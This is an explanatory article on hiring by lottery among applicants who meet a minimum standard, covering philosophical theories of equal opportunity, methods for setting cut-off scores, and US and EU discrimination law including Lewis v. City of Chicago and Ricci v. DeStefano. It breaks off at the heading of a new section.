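# Hiring by Lottery Among Minimally Qualified Candidates

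## The proposal and the two ideas of equal opportunity behind it

In hiring by lottery among minimally qualified candidates, an employer sets a standard in advance, rejects everyone who falls below it, and picks at random among the rest. Most employers have a minimum of some kind, but they then look for the best person among those who meet it. The main argument for a lottery is that it is fairer. People learn things in a job that help them get the next one, and an employer who always hires the best-prepared applicant gives that chance to learn to people who have already had plenty of it.

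Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, described a law firm that hires in roughly this way. Falaah Arif Khan and Julia Stoyanovich were at New York University and Eleni Manis at the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group. Most of their paper concerns automated decision systems, meaning software that scores or screens people for jobs, loans and college places, and how its designers should choose among rival definitions of fairness. The law firm takes up one paragraph. It needs paralegals, and it decides that the least it can accept is someone trained and certified. It shortlists every applicant who meets that bar, draws lots to decide whom to interview, and is willing to train the people it takes on. (The wording leaves it unclear whether an applicant with the skills but without the certificate would pass.)

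The draw decides only whom the firm interviews. Arif Khan and colleagues do not explain what the interview is for, though its purpose greatly affects each applicant's chance of a job. Suppose 60 certified paralegals apply for three posts and the firm draws 12 names. If the interview only confirms that people are who they claim to be, and the firm then draws again, each of the 60 has a one-in-twenty chance of a job. If the interviewers instead pick the three best of the 12, the lottery only decides who enters an ordinary contest. Provided they judge accurately, the strongest applicant then has a one-in-five chance and the weakest has none.

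A second example in the same paper has the same gap. A company is building an engineering unit and decides it only needs people who know the fundamentals of software engineering and can code, with or without a degree. Every applicant gets a short take-home assignment, and everyone who completes it successfully advances. Depending on how many do, the company then shortlists and interviews by lottery. Alternatively, Arif Khan and colleagues write, it shortlists a diverse set of candidates to begin correcting the demographic imbalance in the office.

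### Formal equal opportunity and the warrior society

Formal equal opportunity is the view that a position should be open to all and go to the applicant with the best relevant qualifications. Not all philosophers use "formal" for both requirements. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* uses it only for openness and the absence of discrimination, and calls the rule that the best qualified must win "meritocratic". An older version of the entry includes both under "formal", as do Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich. A lottery above a minimum meets the requirement of openness, since anyone may apply and only job-relevant standards exclude people, but it drops the requirement that the best qualified must win, because a better-qualified candidate can lose the draw to a worse one.

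The formal view forbids an employer to hire on family connections, race or sex, and Arif Khan and colleagues think it also forbids inaccurate tests whose errors favor the privileged. Their example is the SAT, the American college entrance test, which overstates how well students will do at college if they can pay for a lot of preparation and understates it if they cannot. A college that trusts those scores is failing to find the best qualified students, even by its own standards.

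Even a perfectly accurate test can fall short of equal opportunity. In *The Idea of Equality* (1962), the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society that gives great prestige to its warriors, who need physical strength for their duties. Warriors used to come only from certain wealthy families. Reformers then open the class to everyone through a fair competition, but almost nothing changes, because the rest of the population is too undernourished to win. The wealthy reply that the competition excludes people for being weak, not for being poor, and that it is unfortunate that the poor are also weak. Williams calls this answer feeble and even cynical, because everyone in the society knows that the poor are weak from hunger caused by poverty, and they could do something about it. He therefore sets a stronger requirement, that people from all sections of society have an equal chance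 of satisfying the grounds of selection.

People disagree about how far that requirement reaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the story to show why. Suppose everyone now eats properly, but only schools for the rich teach swordsmanship. The state then brings the same lessons to every school, and rich parents respond by hiring private tutors. Someone could reasonably say that opportunity became equal when everyone ate properly, or when every school taught swordsmanship, or that it is still unequal.

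The effect of a lottery in the warrior society would depend on where the minimum is set. If the minimum is what a well-fed recruit can lift, the poor fail before the draw and the lottery selects only among the rich. If it is low enough for many of the poor to pass, a child who passes without a tutor has the same chance as one who had the best tutor. A lottery can therefore cancel advantages above the minimum, but not those that determine who reaches it. The same limit applies when the minimum for a job is a paralegal certificate, which takes time and money to earn.

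Williams also distinguishes three kinds of scarce goods. Some are scarce by their nature, such as positions of command, since not everyone can be in charge. Others are scarce because not everyone meets the conditions for them. The third kind are scarce only because there are too few for everyone who does meet the conditions, and these, he writes, have to be rationed by some system. The law firm's three posts for sixty certified paralegals are of this third kind. An employer who ranks the candidates rations the posts by raising the standard until only three people meet it, while an employer who uses a lottery keeps the standard at what the work requires and draws three names at random.

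### Before and after the contest

Arif Khan and colleagues divide the complaint against the formal view into two problems. The "before" problem, which the warrior society illustrates, is that people use their privileges to build qualifications. By the time of the contest, the privilege has become a relevant skill, and under the formal view the employer should reward that skill.

The "after" problem is that winning one competition makes it easier to win the next. A new hire gains training and experience and is a stronger candidate next time, while the person who just missed the job is no stronger and may be weaker. Their example is an applicant with bad credit who gets a loan at a very high interest rate. Although each lending decision may be accurate, the high rate makes default more likely, default damages the applicant's credit record, and the next loan offer is even worse.

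The two problems reinforce each other. Suppose an investment bank gives women smaller portfolios, fewer responsibilities and slower promotion. Years later, when the bank fills senior posts strictly on merit, men get them because by then they really are better qualified. An observer sees the difference in experience but not the discrimination that caused it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering". She points out that American law forbids employers to discriminate by race in on-the-job training, but allows them to prefer people who are more skilled because they got more of that training.

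A developmental opportunity is a place, such as a job or a course, that builds the qualifications needed in later competitions. The unequal supply of these opportunities connects the two problems. Under a lottery, the winners would still get the training and pull ahead of the losers, so advantages would still accumulate. But among people who pass the minimum, the draw can weaken the link between being ahead before it and being ahead afterwards.

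### Three substantive views, and a refusal

Substantive equal opportunity is the view that people must also have had a fair chance to acquire qualifications, or must get one now. It has several versions, and none of the main ones recommends a hiring lottery.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, called his version fair equality of opportunity. Under this principle, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects of success, whatever social class they come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle supplements open competition, in which the best qualified are chosen. A follower of Rawls would therefore presumably want the law firm to rank its applicants if schooling were fair, and could support the lottery only as a remedy for unfair schooling.

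Rawls's principle is also hard to apply in hiring decisions. Class affects how far people develop their talents and how hard they try, so an employer who rewards developed talent also rewards class. Selecting for native talent instead would not solve this, because native talent alone does not qualify someone for a job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tall and exceptionally athletic person who has never practised basketball and so is not well qualified for the team. The principle also leaves the "after" problem unsolved, since it permits early winners to collect later advantages so long as the early contest was fair. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls this kind of structure a "bottleneck" and proposes opening more routes to the same goods.

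Luck egalitarians go further than Rawls. They hold that only people's responsible choices should affect how well they do. Rich parents and natural talent should not, because nobody chooses them. Philosophers in this tradition call such unchosen advantages and disadvantages "brute luck". The view usually concerns a person's life as a whole, so according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can tolerate unequal chances at a particular job if people's overall prospects are equal.

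Applying this idea requires separating effort from circumstance. The economist John Roemer proposed getting around this difficulty by sorting people into "types" who share the same circumstances, such as family income, and comparing each person only with others of the same type. If a score of 600 puts an applicant at the 80th percentile among applicants from poor families, and 700 does the same among those from rich families, Roemer treats the two as having made the same degree of effort. Arif Khan and colleagues like this method but say it has a problem of apples and oranges, because it finds the best apples and the best oranges but gives no guidance on choosing between them. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022), a survey of computer methods, mentions one practical answer, which is to rank each group separately and take a specified number from the top of each list,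 though someone still has to choose that number.

The 2021 paper then rejects dividing a candidate's qualifications into an earned part and an unearned part. Its first reason is that the two cannot be separated. A child grows up in a circus family, which is luck. She has a gift for acrobatics and puts effort into practising. Her family sees this and coaches her, which is luck again, and she responds by practising harder. No one can say what share of her final skill is her own doing. Arif Khan and colleagues add that there is nothing wrong in itself with acrobats raising acrobats, but that a background becomes a problem when it puts people ahead in almost every field or shuts them out of almost every field.

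The second reason is that employers need people who are qualified, not people who would have been qualified under better circumstances, just as banks need borrowers who will actually repay. An assessment becomes less useful to the decision-maker as it moves further from a candidate's real abilities.

The second reason is the stronger objection to using Roemer's method in hiring. The best candidate of one type may be less able to do the job than the second-best of another. The circus story shows that nobody can split one person's skill, but Roemer doesn't try to. He compares whole skills within a type.

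### The spectrum and the four claims

Because Arif Khan and colleagues reject the split, they need another account of what "substantive" means. They propose treating each hiring, lending or admissions decision as an occasion to distribute developmental opportunities ahead of future competitions. They acknowledge that this departs from Rawls's view. In slides for a tutorial the same year, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich titled the idea "Substantive EOP, take 2" and noted that Rawls was concerned with opportunities people get before they compete.

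Under that definition, formal and substantive equal opportunity are two ends of a line. A selector at the formal end rewards the qualifications people already have, while one at the substantive end spreads the chance to acquire them. The paper treats neither extreme as desirable in general and places six cases along the line, from most formal to most substantive.

| Case | What decides |
| --- | --- |
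| A. A footrace against a king | Who runs fastest, however they came to be fast |
| B. Bank loans | Creditworthiness today, with no regard to race, gender or disability |
| C. Blind auditions for a talent show | The voice, with some weight for who would gain from the coaching |
| D. Hiring | A minimum, then a lottery or a deliberately diverse shortlist, then training |
| E. College admissions | The top applicants within each of Roemer's types |
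| F. A society that shuts whole groups out of most careers | Who needs the chance to develop |

Hiring sits just past the middle, toward the substantive view, though the paper is not quite consistent about this. It first describes the law firm's decision as governed mostly by the substantive view, and a few sentences later as midway between the two views. It places college admissions closer to the substantive end because a company bears the whole cost of training its recruits, whereas a university shares the cost with its students and can better afford to take people for their promise.

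Arif Khan and colleagues make four claims for the law firm's procedure:

1. The firm keeps the qualifications it needs, because nobody below the minimum enters the draw.
2. The firm takes account of the fact that a job shapes people's later chances to develop skills and compete.
3. The firm takes account of the fact that the qualifications people bring reflect their privilege or disadvantage.
4. The firm does not have to split anyone's qualifications into effort and circumstance, or ignore the part a candidate did not deserve.

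They offer these as features of an imagined firm, so there are no figures on who was hired or how well the recruits did.

The claims about later chances and about privilege are worded as claims about what the firm has in mind, but a firm that ranked its applicants could be just as aware of both facts. The claims support the lottery only if they mean that the draw changes who gets the jobs. Whether it does depends on who applies, where the minimum standard is set, and how much the applicants above it differ.

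The lottery does avoid splitting a candidate's qualifications into deserved and undeserved parts, but in a way that should worry an employer. The firm ignores all skill above the minimum, deserved or not. If one certified candidate has ten years of excellent work and another has an expensive education, neither advantage counts for anything. This respects the circus acrobat, whose skill nobody has to dissect, but it does not obviously respect the employer's interest in real ability, which was the paper's better reason for refusing the split.

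None of the four claims applies only to lotteries. The diverse shortlist in the software example satisfies all of them. A firm that took certified paralegals in the order they applied would also keep its minimum without examining anyone's qualifications in detail. Any argument that drawing lots is especially fair has to come from outside the 2021 paper.

### What became of the example

A year later, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022) reworked their framework in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, starting from two principles. The first, fair contests, requires competitions to judge people only on relevant merit. The second, fair life chances, requires that people's prospects over a whole lifetime not depend on morally arbitrary facts such as race or parents' income. They also borrow Fishkin's "formal-plus" view, which calls for correcting a test when its errors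 correlate with group membership, if necessary by giving bonus points to people whose future performance the test predictably underrates.

A table with four cells replaces the line from formal to substantive equal opportunity. Formal equal opportunity and formal-plus both call for a fair contest, the first based on past performance and the second on future performance. Luck egalitarianism and Rawls's view both call for fair life chances, the first by correcting for the past and the second by evening out people's future prospects. In the 2021 paper, the lottery was a compromise partway along the line, but the table has no intermediate position for it.

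The paper also drops both hiring examples and uses college admissions and COMPAS instead. COMPAS is a program that predicts whether people awaiting trial will reoffend, and Arif Khan and colleagues think nobody should use it. The word "lottery" now appears only in Rawls's sense, for the accidents of birth that give people their talents and social position. Khan and colleagues do still endorse one use of randomness, a statistical method that assigns good outcomes at random to people whose scores fall between two thresholds, which are set separately for each group. The method is meant to equalise error rates between groups, not to give every qualified person the same chance.

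The admissions example keeps part of the law firm's approach, which was to select people and then help them. Alice and Bob are at the same percentile of their respective groups, but Alice's group is disadvantaged. The Rawlsian college admits both and also gives Alice tutoring and a scholarship, because she would otherwise have to work harder than Bob to do equally well. But the college selects Alice by comparing her with her own group. The 2022 paper describes the luck-egalitarian version of this as adjusting scores until they reflect only morally relevant effort, which is very close to the split that the lottery was supposed to make unnecessary.

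Arif Khan and colleagues do not say why they dropped the lottery, so the change can't be taken as a retraction. They did become warier of simple remedies. In 2021 they praised "Ban the Box" laws, which stop employers asking about criminal records on application forms, as a powerful step towards fairness. By 2022 they were citing field studies in which employers without that information guessed from applicants' race who had a record, which hurt young Black men who had none. The text of 2022 course slides by Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich labels hiring with "fair contest" and "fair life prospects" but does not mention a lottery. Black (2025), *Algorithmic fairness continued*, a lecture for a New York University course, still presents the "before" and "after" problems and the apples-and-oranges problem, but its slide text does not mention a hiring lottery either.

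## How a minimum qualification is set and what the law asks of it

The employer's main decision in a hiring lottery is where to set the minimum qualification. An applicant who barely meets it has the same chance as the strongest applicant, while one who just misses it has none. When an employer ranks applicants instead, setting the pass mark slightly too low or too high often makes no difference, because the jobs are filled well before the employer reaches applicants near the mark.

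### Three meanings of "minimum"

A minimum qualification can be the level at which someone is able to do the work, the requirement an employer advertises, or a moral standard. Under the moral standard, a candidate meets the minimum if it would be unreasonable to turn them away as unqualified, after weighing their interest in a chance against the employer's interest in good work.

The law firm advertises for certified paralegals, but the work may only need someone who can draft and file routine documents without a lawyer having to redo them. If a bright applicant without a certificate could learn the job in a month at little cost to the firm, the moral standard may be lower than both having a certificate and being able to do the work when hired.

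College degrees are a well-documented case of employers asking for more than the work needs. In *Dismissed by Degrees* (2017), Joseph Fuller, Manjari Raman and colleagues compared the education that job advertisements asked for with the education of people already doing the jobs. In 2015, 67 percent of American advertisements for production supervisors asked for a college degree, but only 16 percent of working production supervisors had one. Changes in the work could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, since so many people were doing the job without a degree.

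Deleting a degree requirement from the advertisement doesn't achieve much by itself. *Skills-Based Hiring* (2024), by Matt Sigelman, Joseph Fuller and Alex Martin, examined large firms that had dropped degree requirements for particular roles. The share of new hires without degrees in those roles rose by about 3.5 percentage points, and the paper estimated that the change affected fewer than one in 700 American hires a year. Managers could still prefer graduates when they chose among the applicants. A lottery would prevent that, provided the employer had actually removed the degree from the minimum qualifications.

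Some cut-offs are not minimums in any of these senses, because they depend on who else applied. In September 2025 OPM, the US government's personnel office, issued a "rule of many" for federal hiring, which lets an agency consider a larger group of top candidates than the old limit of three. According to FedManager's *Federal Hiring*, agencies can base the cut-off on a job analysis or on business necessity, or simply take a set number or percentage of the top-ranked applicants. With a cut-off at the top 10 percent, the same person could pass one month and fail the next. An employer who drew lots among applicants above such a cut-off would be choosing only from the top-ranked, and might exclude many people who could do the job.

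### How employers set a cut-off score

An employer who wants to base the minimum qualification on the work itself starts with a job analysis. Analysts watch people do the job, list the tasks, and ask experienced workers how often each task comes up and how much harm a mistake would do. They then work out which skills the important tasks require and which of those a recruit must have on the first day. A firm that intends to train its recruits should choose the first-day skills with particular care, because the minimum should exclude anything the firm is willing to teach.

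The job analysis produces a list of skills, and the employer still needs a number. One widely used way to get it is the Angoff method, which the American test specialist William Angoff described in 1971. It usually goes like this:

1. The employer brings together a panel of judges who know the job well.
2. The judges agree on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who is only just good enough.
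3. Each judge goes through the test and estimates, for every question, the probability that a borderline candidate would get it right.
4. Each judge adds up these probabilities, which gives the score that he or she expects from a borderline candidate.
5. The employer averages the judges' totals to get the cut-off.

Here is an invented example with five questions and three judges.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
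| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Total | 3.40 | 3.05 | 3.75 |

The average is 3.4 out of 5, or 68 percent. A panel of people like Judge B would have set the pass mark at 61 percent, and a panel of people like Judge C would have set it at 75 percent. Many employers therefore add a second round, in which the judges see one another's estimates and the results of real test-takers and can revise their own estimates. This brings the estimates closer together but doesn't ensure that they are accurate. A National Academy of Education panel that reviewed the method's use in American school testing in 1993 thought it was nearly impossible for judges to estimate such probabilities.

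An employer with good records can instead compare existing staff's test scores with how well they do the job, and set the line where predicted performance becomes acceptable. But the data rarely show a natural place to draw it. Coward and Sackett (1990), in *Linearity of Ability-Performance Relationships*, looked for bends in the relation between ability scores and job performance across many studies of one American test battery, and found about as many as chance would produce. Performance mostly rises in a straight line as scores rise. Someone one point below the cut-off is therefore likely to perform only very slightly worse than someone one point above it, and somebody has to decide how much performance is enough. That decision depends on how serious mistakes would be, what training costs and what the employer owes to applicants, so it remains partly a moral question even when the statistics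 are good.

### Mistakes near the line

Tests also put some people on the wrong side of the cutoff. A person's "true score" is the average they would get over many equivalent tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in true scores; the rest comes from luck on the day. If a test has a respectable reliability of 0.8 and applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the luck is √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.45.

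An applicant whose true score is 0.2 standard deviations below the cut-off passes if luck adds at least 0.2 to her score, which is about 0.45 standard deviations of luck. If luck follows a normal curve, this happens about 33 percent of the time, and an applicant who is truly 0.2 above the cut-off fails just as often. The chance of passing drops to 13 percent for someone half a standard deviation below the cut-off and to about 1 percent for someone a full standard deviation below it. With two independent attempts, the chance that the applicant at 0.2 below passes at least once rises to about 55 percent.

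These errors have different consequences under a lottery and under ranking. If the cut-off is at the applicants' average score, about 15 percent of those who pass have true scores below it. A lottery hires them at the same rate as others who pass, so about 15 percent of recruits will fall short of the standard the employer thought it was enforcing. An employer who hired only the top tenth of scorers would take almost none of them. Most of these recruits miss the standard by a small amount, which would hardly matter in many jobs. Where it did matter, the employer could raise the cut-off, but it would then reject more people who could do the work.

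### The four-fifths rule and the Uniform Guidelines

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court extended it to rules that look neutral but exclude one group more than another without sufficient reason, which lawyers call disparate impact. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had required a high-school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of its Black men. Employees hired before the requirement who had neither the diploma nor a pass on the test were still doing the work satisfactorily. The company's minimum was higher than the work needed, and the Court ruled against it.

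Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The National Women's Law Center (2026), which defends the doctrine, and the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues for restricting it, describe the same three steps for deciding a claim. The applicant first shows that a specific practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to another practice that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity. The two disagree about how hard each step should be.

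The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, set out a four-fifths rule for identifying disparate impact, also called adverse impact. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through. Agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is only a rough guide, since a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are tiny.

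Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for ten posts, and 60 of the men and 42 of the women pass the test. The ratio is 42/60, or 0.70, which is below four fifths. The employer then draws ten names from the 102 people who passed, giving each a chance of 9.8 percent. Before the test, a man's chance of a job was 5.9 percent and a woman's was 4.1 percent, and the ratio of these is still 0.70. Because an equal draw multiplies both groups' pass rates by the same number, it leaves the expected ratio exactly where the minimum put it. (Any one draw can of course come out better or worse.)

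If a procedure has adverse impact, the guidelines ask the employer to validate it, meaning to produce evidence that it is related to the job. The employer can show that scores go with job performance, that the test is a fair sample of the work, or that it measures a trait the work requires. The guidelines also contain three pieces of advice that matter for a lottery:

- Employers should normally set a cut-off at the level of proficiency they expect from acceptable workers. They may use a higher one when they rank applicants on a properly validated test and lower scorers would have little chance anyway, but they should consider the effect on different groups.
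- If ranking has more adverse impact than using the same test as pass or fail, the employer needs enough evidence to support ranking in particular. Evidence that justifies a pass mark may not be enough.
- If a requirement has adverse impact, employers should avoid selecting people on things that recruits normally learn in a brief orientation.

An employer who sets a modest pass mark, draws lots above it and trains the winners would be following this advice quite closely. But the pass mark still needs a justification, and a fair second stage does not supply one. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state had given a written test to employees who wanted to become supervisors, and Black candidates passed at about 68 percent of the white rate. The state then favored Black candidates among those who passed, and in the end promoted 22.9 percent of the Black candidates and 13.5 percent of the white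 ones. The Supreme Court still ruled, by five votes to four, that Black candidates who had failed the test could sue. It reasoned that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, so the state could not justify excluding someone with a bad test by pointing to the success of others in the same group. An equal lottery is therefore very unlikely to be a defense, since it would preserve the imbalance that the test created, whereas Connecticut's second stage had reversed it.

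### *Lewis v. City of Chicago*

For several years Chicago used a lottery to choose firefighter candidates from applicants above a cut-off score, and it lost in court over the cut-off. In July 1995 more than 26,000 people took the written exam, which had a pass mark of 65 out of 100. According to *Lewis v. Chicago*, an account of the case by the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, the city expected to hire 600 to 800 people over the next three to five years. It therefore decided to call up the approximately 2,000 applicants who had scored 89 or more, whom it labeled "well qualified". It called them in random order to reduce the effect on minorities. Gutman explains in *7th Circuit Rules in LEWIS V. CHICAGO* that those called moved on to a physical test, a background check and a medical exam. The city told applicants who had scored from 65 to 88 that they had passed and were "qualified",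 but that it would probably not call them.

White applicants made up 75.8 percent of the well-qualified group and African Americans 11.5 percent, or about 230 people. More than 6,000 other African Americans scored between 65 and 88, so fewer than one in twenty African Americans who passed the examination entered the draw. White test-takers were about five times as likely as African Americans to score 89 or higher, a selection-rate ratio of about 0.2.

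The city drew names eleven times between 1996 and 2002 and hired more than 1,000 firefighters, according to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2014). By the last round, according to the Supreme Court's opinion, the city had used up everyone who scored 89 or more, so it filled the remaining places from the group between 65 and 88. It had earlier told people in that group not to expect a call. The cut-off therefore determined who was called first, and the lottery determined only the order in which people above it were called.

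In March 1997, Crawford Smith, an African American applicant from the "qualified" group, complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. A class action on behalf of more than 6,000 African American applicants followed in 1998. *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), a summary by the law firm Proskauer, reports that the city conceded the 89-point line had a "severe disparate impact" but argued that business necessity justified it. The trial court rejected that defense. The Legal Defense Fund, whose director-counsel argued the applicants' case in the Supreme Court, quotes the court's finding that 89 was a "statistically meaningless" benchmark that gave no useful information about the relative abilities of people who had passed. The city had also chosen it against its own expert's advice.

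The appeals were about the 300-day deadline for applicants to complain to the EEOC. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that the 300 days began when the city sorted the scores into categories. In May 2010 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed this in an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia, holding that applicants could bring a new claim each time the city used the cut-off to pick firefighters. An employer who keeps a list of qualified people and draws from it over several years can therefore face, after each draw, a new claim over how people got onto the list.

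The trial judge had ordered Chicago to hire 132 members of the class, chosen at random, and to divide back pay among the rest. The court thought the city would have hired that many more African Americans without the cut-off. The city's original lottery was among applicants who scored above 89, while the court-ordered one was among class members who had scored at least 65. The first of the eleven original draws turned out to be too old for a claim because it took place 319 days before Smith's complaint, and the number of jobs was later reduced to 111.

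Drawing at random may even have hurt the city's defense. Justia's *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2011), a summary of the Seventh Circuit's final ruling, notes that hiring the highest scorers first might have served a business necessity, but that the city had instead used the cut-off repeatedly to form random batches. If a score of 98 predicts a better firefighter than a score of 89, an employer has a reason to rank. Because Chicago treated 98 and 89 as equal, it needed a separate reason to treat 88 differently from 89. A cut-off can make sense when, for example, a firefighter must be strong enough to lift the equipment but extra strength may add little. But Chicago had chosen its number largely by how many people it wanted to call.

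### *Ricci v. DeStefano* and the motive for a lottery

The year before Chicago lost in *Lewis* for continuing to use a test score, New Haven, Connecticut, lost a Supreme Court case for discarding test results. In 2003, 77 of its firefighters took an examination for promotion to lieutenant. Twenty-five of the 43 white candidates passed, as did 6 of the 19 Black candidates and 3 of the 15 Hispanic candidates. There were eight vacancies, and under the city's ranking rules only the top ten scorers, all of them white, were eligible. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. The Court held that an employer may not take such a step because of race unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable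 for disparate impact.

A lottery among the 34 people who met New Haven's pass mark would have produced a different result from ranking, with the nine who were Black or Hispanic receiving about two of the eight posts on average. The Black selection-rate ratio would still have been only 0.54, because that was the ratio at the pass mark.

But New Haven could not safely have switched to a lottery after seeing the scores. The Court considered a similar idea, banding, in which an employer treats nearby scores as equal, and said that adopting it after the test to improve minority candidates' results would have been unlawful. The Court still allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer who wants a lottery should therefore set the minimum qualification and decide to use a draw before anyone applies. When *Lewis*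 followed *Ricci*, some lawyers complained in the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Disparate impact case creates more confusion* (2010) that employers now had even more trouble knowing what to do.

The employer's motive has since become a bigger risk. In its 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel says that even a race-neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, a company could lawfully adopt a lottery to give every qualified applicant a chance, but not to hire more Black engineers. Courts have not clearly gone that far. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a race-neutral change to admissions at a selective Virginia high school, although opponents said the change was meant to achieve racial balance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the Office of Legal Counsel relies on Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from that refusal.

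The diverse shortlist that Arif Khan and colleagues offered their software company as an alternative to a lottery faces a more immediate legal risk. The EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026) lists "diverse slate policies" among the practices that may amount to intentional discrimination. In the United States, a lottery with equal odds is now legally much safer than a diverse shortlist.

### What is still in force in late 2026

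Disparate impact remains part of Title VII, but the EEOC, the federal agency responsible for enforcing it, has largely stopped doing so. President Trump ordered agencies to move away from the doctrine in April 2025. In an internal memorandum that year, the EEOC told staff to close every pending complaint based solely on disparate impact by the end of September, as Franczek P.C.'s *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* (2025) reported. The complainants were to get letters allowing them to sue for themselves. Under the plan of June 4, 2026, which confirmed the policy, the EEOC will not start or continue any disparate-impact litigation and will keep the theory out of its investigations "to the maximum degree possible".

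Five days later the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's interpretation of the law, including the Uniform Guidelines, unconstitutional. It argued mainly that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it, and cited New Haven as an example. It also objected to the burden of validation, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study that relates scores to job performance. Under the much easier test it proposed instead, a requirement need only be a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The Office presumed that aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school diplomas, the requirement at issue in *Griggs*, are job-related.

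If courts accepted this reading, they would uphold almost any minimum. Rejected applicants would also struggle to argue that an employer should have used a lottery above a lower pass mark. They would have to prove that the lottery served the employer equally well, including on cost, and under the opinion, reasonable doubt about an alternative's effectiveness is enough to defeat it. Any employer whose test predicts performance even modestly could raise that doubt, because a lottery makes no use of score differences above the pass mark.

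The opinion is not a court ruling and, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm's commentary, binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former EEOC leaders have attacked the opinion for relying heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and for ignoring how the majority reconciled Title VII's disparate-treatment and disparate-impact provisions. They have a point, because the majority expressly left the constitutional question open. But Scalia predicted that the Court would eventually have to decide it, and today's Court may well be more receptive to his view.

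The EEOC plans to withdraw the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. Its regulatory agenda, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins analyzed in July 2026, scheduled a final rule for November, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the withdrawal had gone to the White House for review, but there were no reports of a final rule by early December. OPM has already removed the guidelines from its own regulations, but still requires federal hiring practices to be job-related and based on a sound job analysis. The withdrawal does not cover the duty to keep selection records, which the government has renewed until June 2029, according to a June report by DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. The EEOC plans to propose ending that duty too.

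An employer who sets a minimum in 2026 faces little risk of federal disparate-impact enforcement, but applicants can still sue under Title VII, as they did in *Lewis*, and some states are enforcing their own disparate-impact rules. Ogletree Deakins therefore advises employers to keep their validation records, and warns that withdrawing the guidelines would remove an accepted method of proving business necessity while leaving the liability in place. Courts may keep using the guidelines' methods because these come partly from testing science and earlier judgments.

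### The European Union

EU law has no four-fifths rule. Its equal treatment directives define indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral rule that puts people of one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. This test is closer to the older, stricter American reading of business necessity than to the one the Justice Department now favors.

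The EU's Court of Justice applied the test to a minimum in *Kalliri* (2017). Greece required everyone entering its police academy to be at least 1.70 meters tall. Marie-Eleni Kalliri was 1.68, so she would have been excluded even if the academy had drawn lots among the eligible candidates. The Court accepted that wanting capable police officers was a legitimate aim, but it observed that some police work needs little physical force, that strength does not necessarily depend on height, and that the academy could test physical ability directly. It left the final decision to the Greek court but made its doubts clear.

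EU law allows more deliberate help for under-represented groups than current American policy does. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court allowed a German state to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women were under-represented, provided the man could still be chosen for reasons specific to him. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted rules that guaranteed interviews to qualified women and reserved training places for them. A European employer therefore has more room to use something like the diverse shortlist, at least where sex is concerned.

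An employer may not, however, use a group preference to hire a weaker candidate over a clearly stronger one. *Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned a Swedish rule for university posts. Universities had to choose a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified candidate of the other sex, unless the gap was so large that the appointment would no longer be objective. The Court rejected the rule as disproportionate. A lottery above a minimum also lets a sufficiently qualified person beat a better-qualified one, but it takes no account of sex, so the ruling does not apply to it. A weighted lottery that gave women a higher chance would be much closer to the Swedish rule.

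National law can be stricter, especially for public jobs. Germany's constitution gives citizens equal access to public office according to their aptitude, qualifications and professional achievements. A German ministry would therefore struggle to defend a lottery among everyone above a modest pass mark, though a private company could hold one.

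## Whether the best-qualified candidate has a claim to the job

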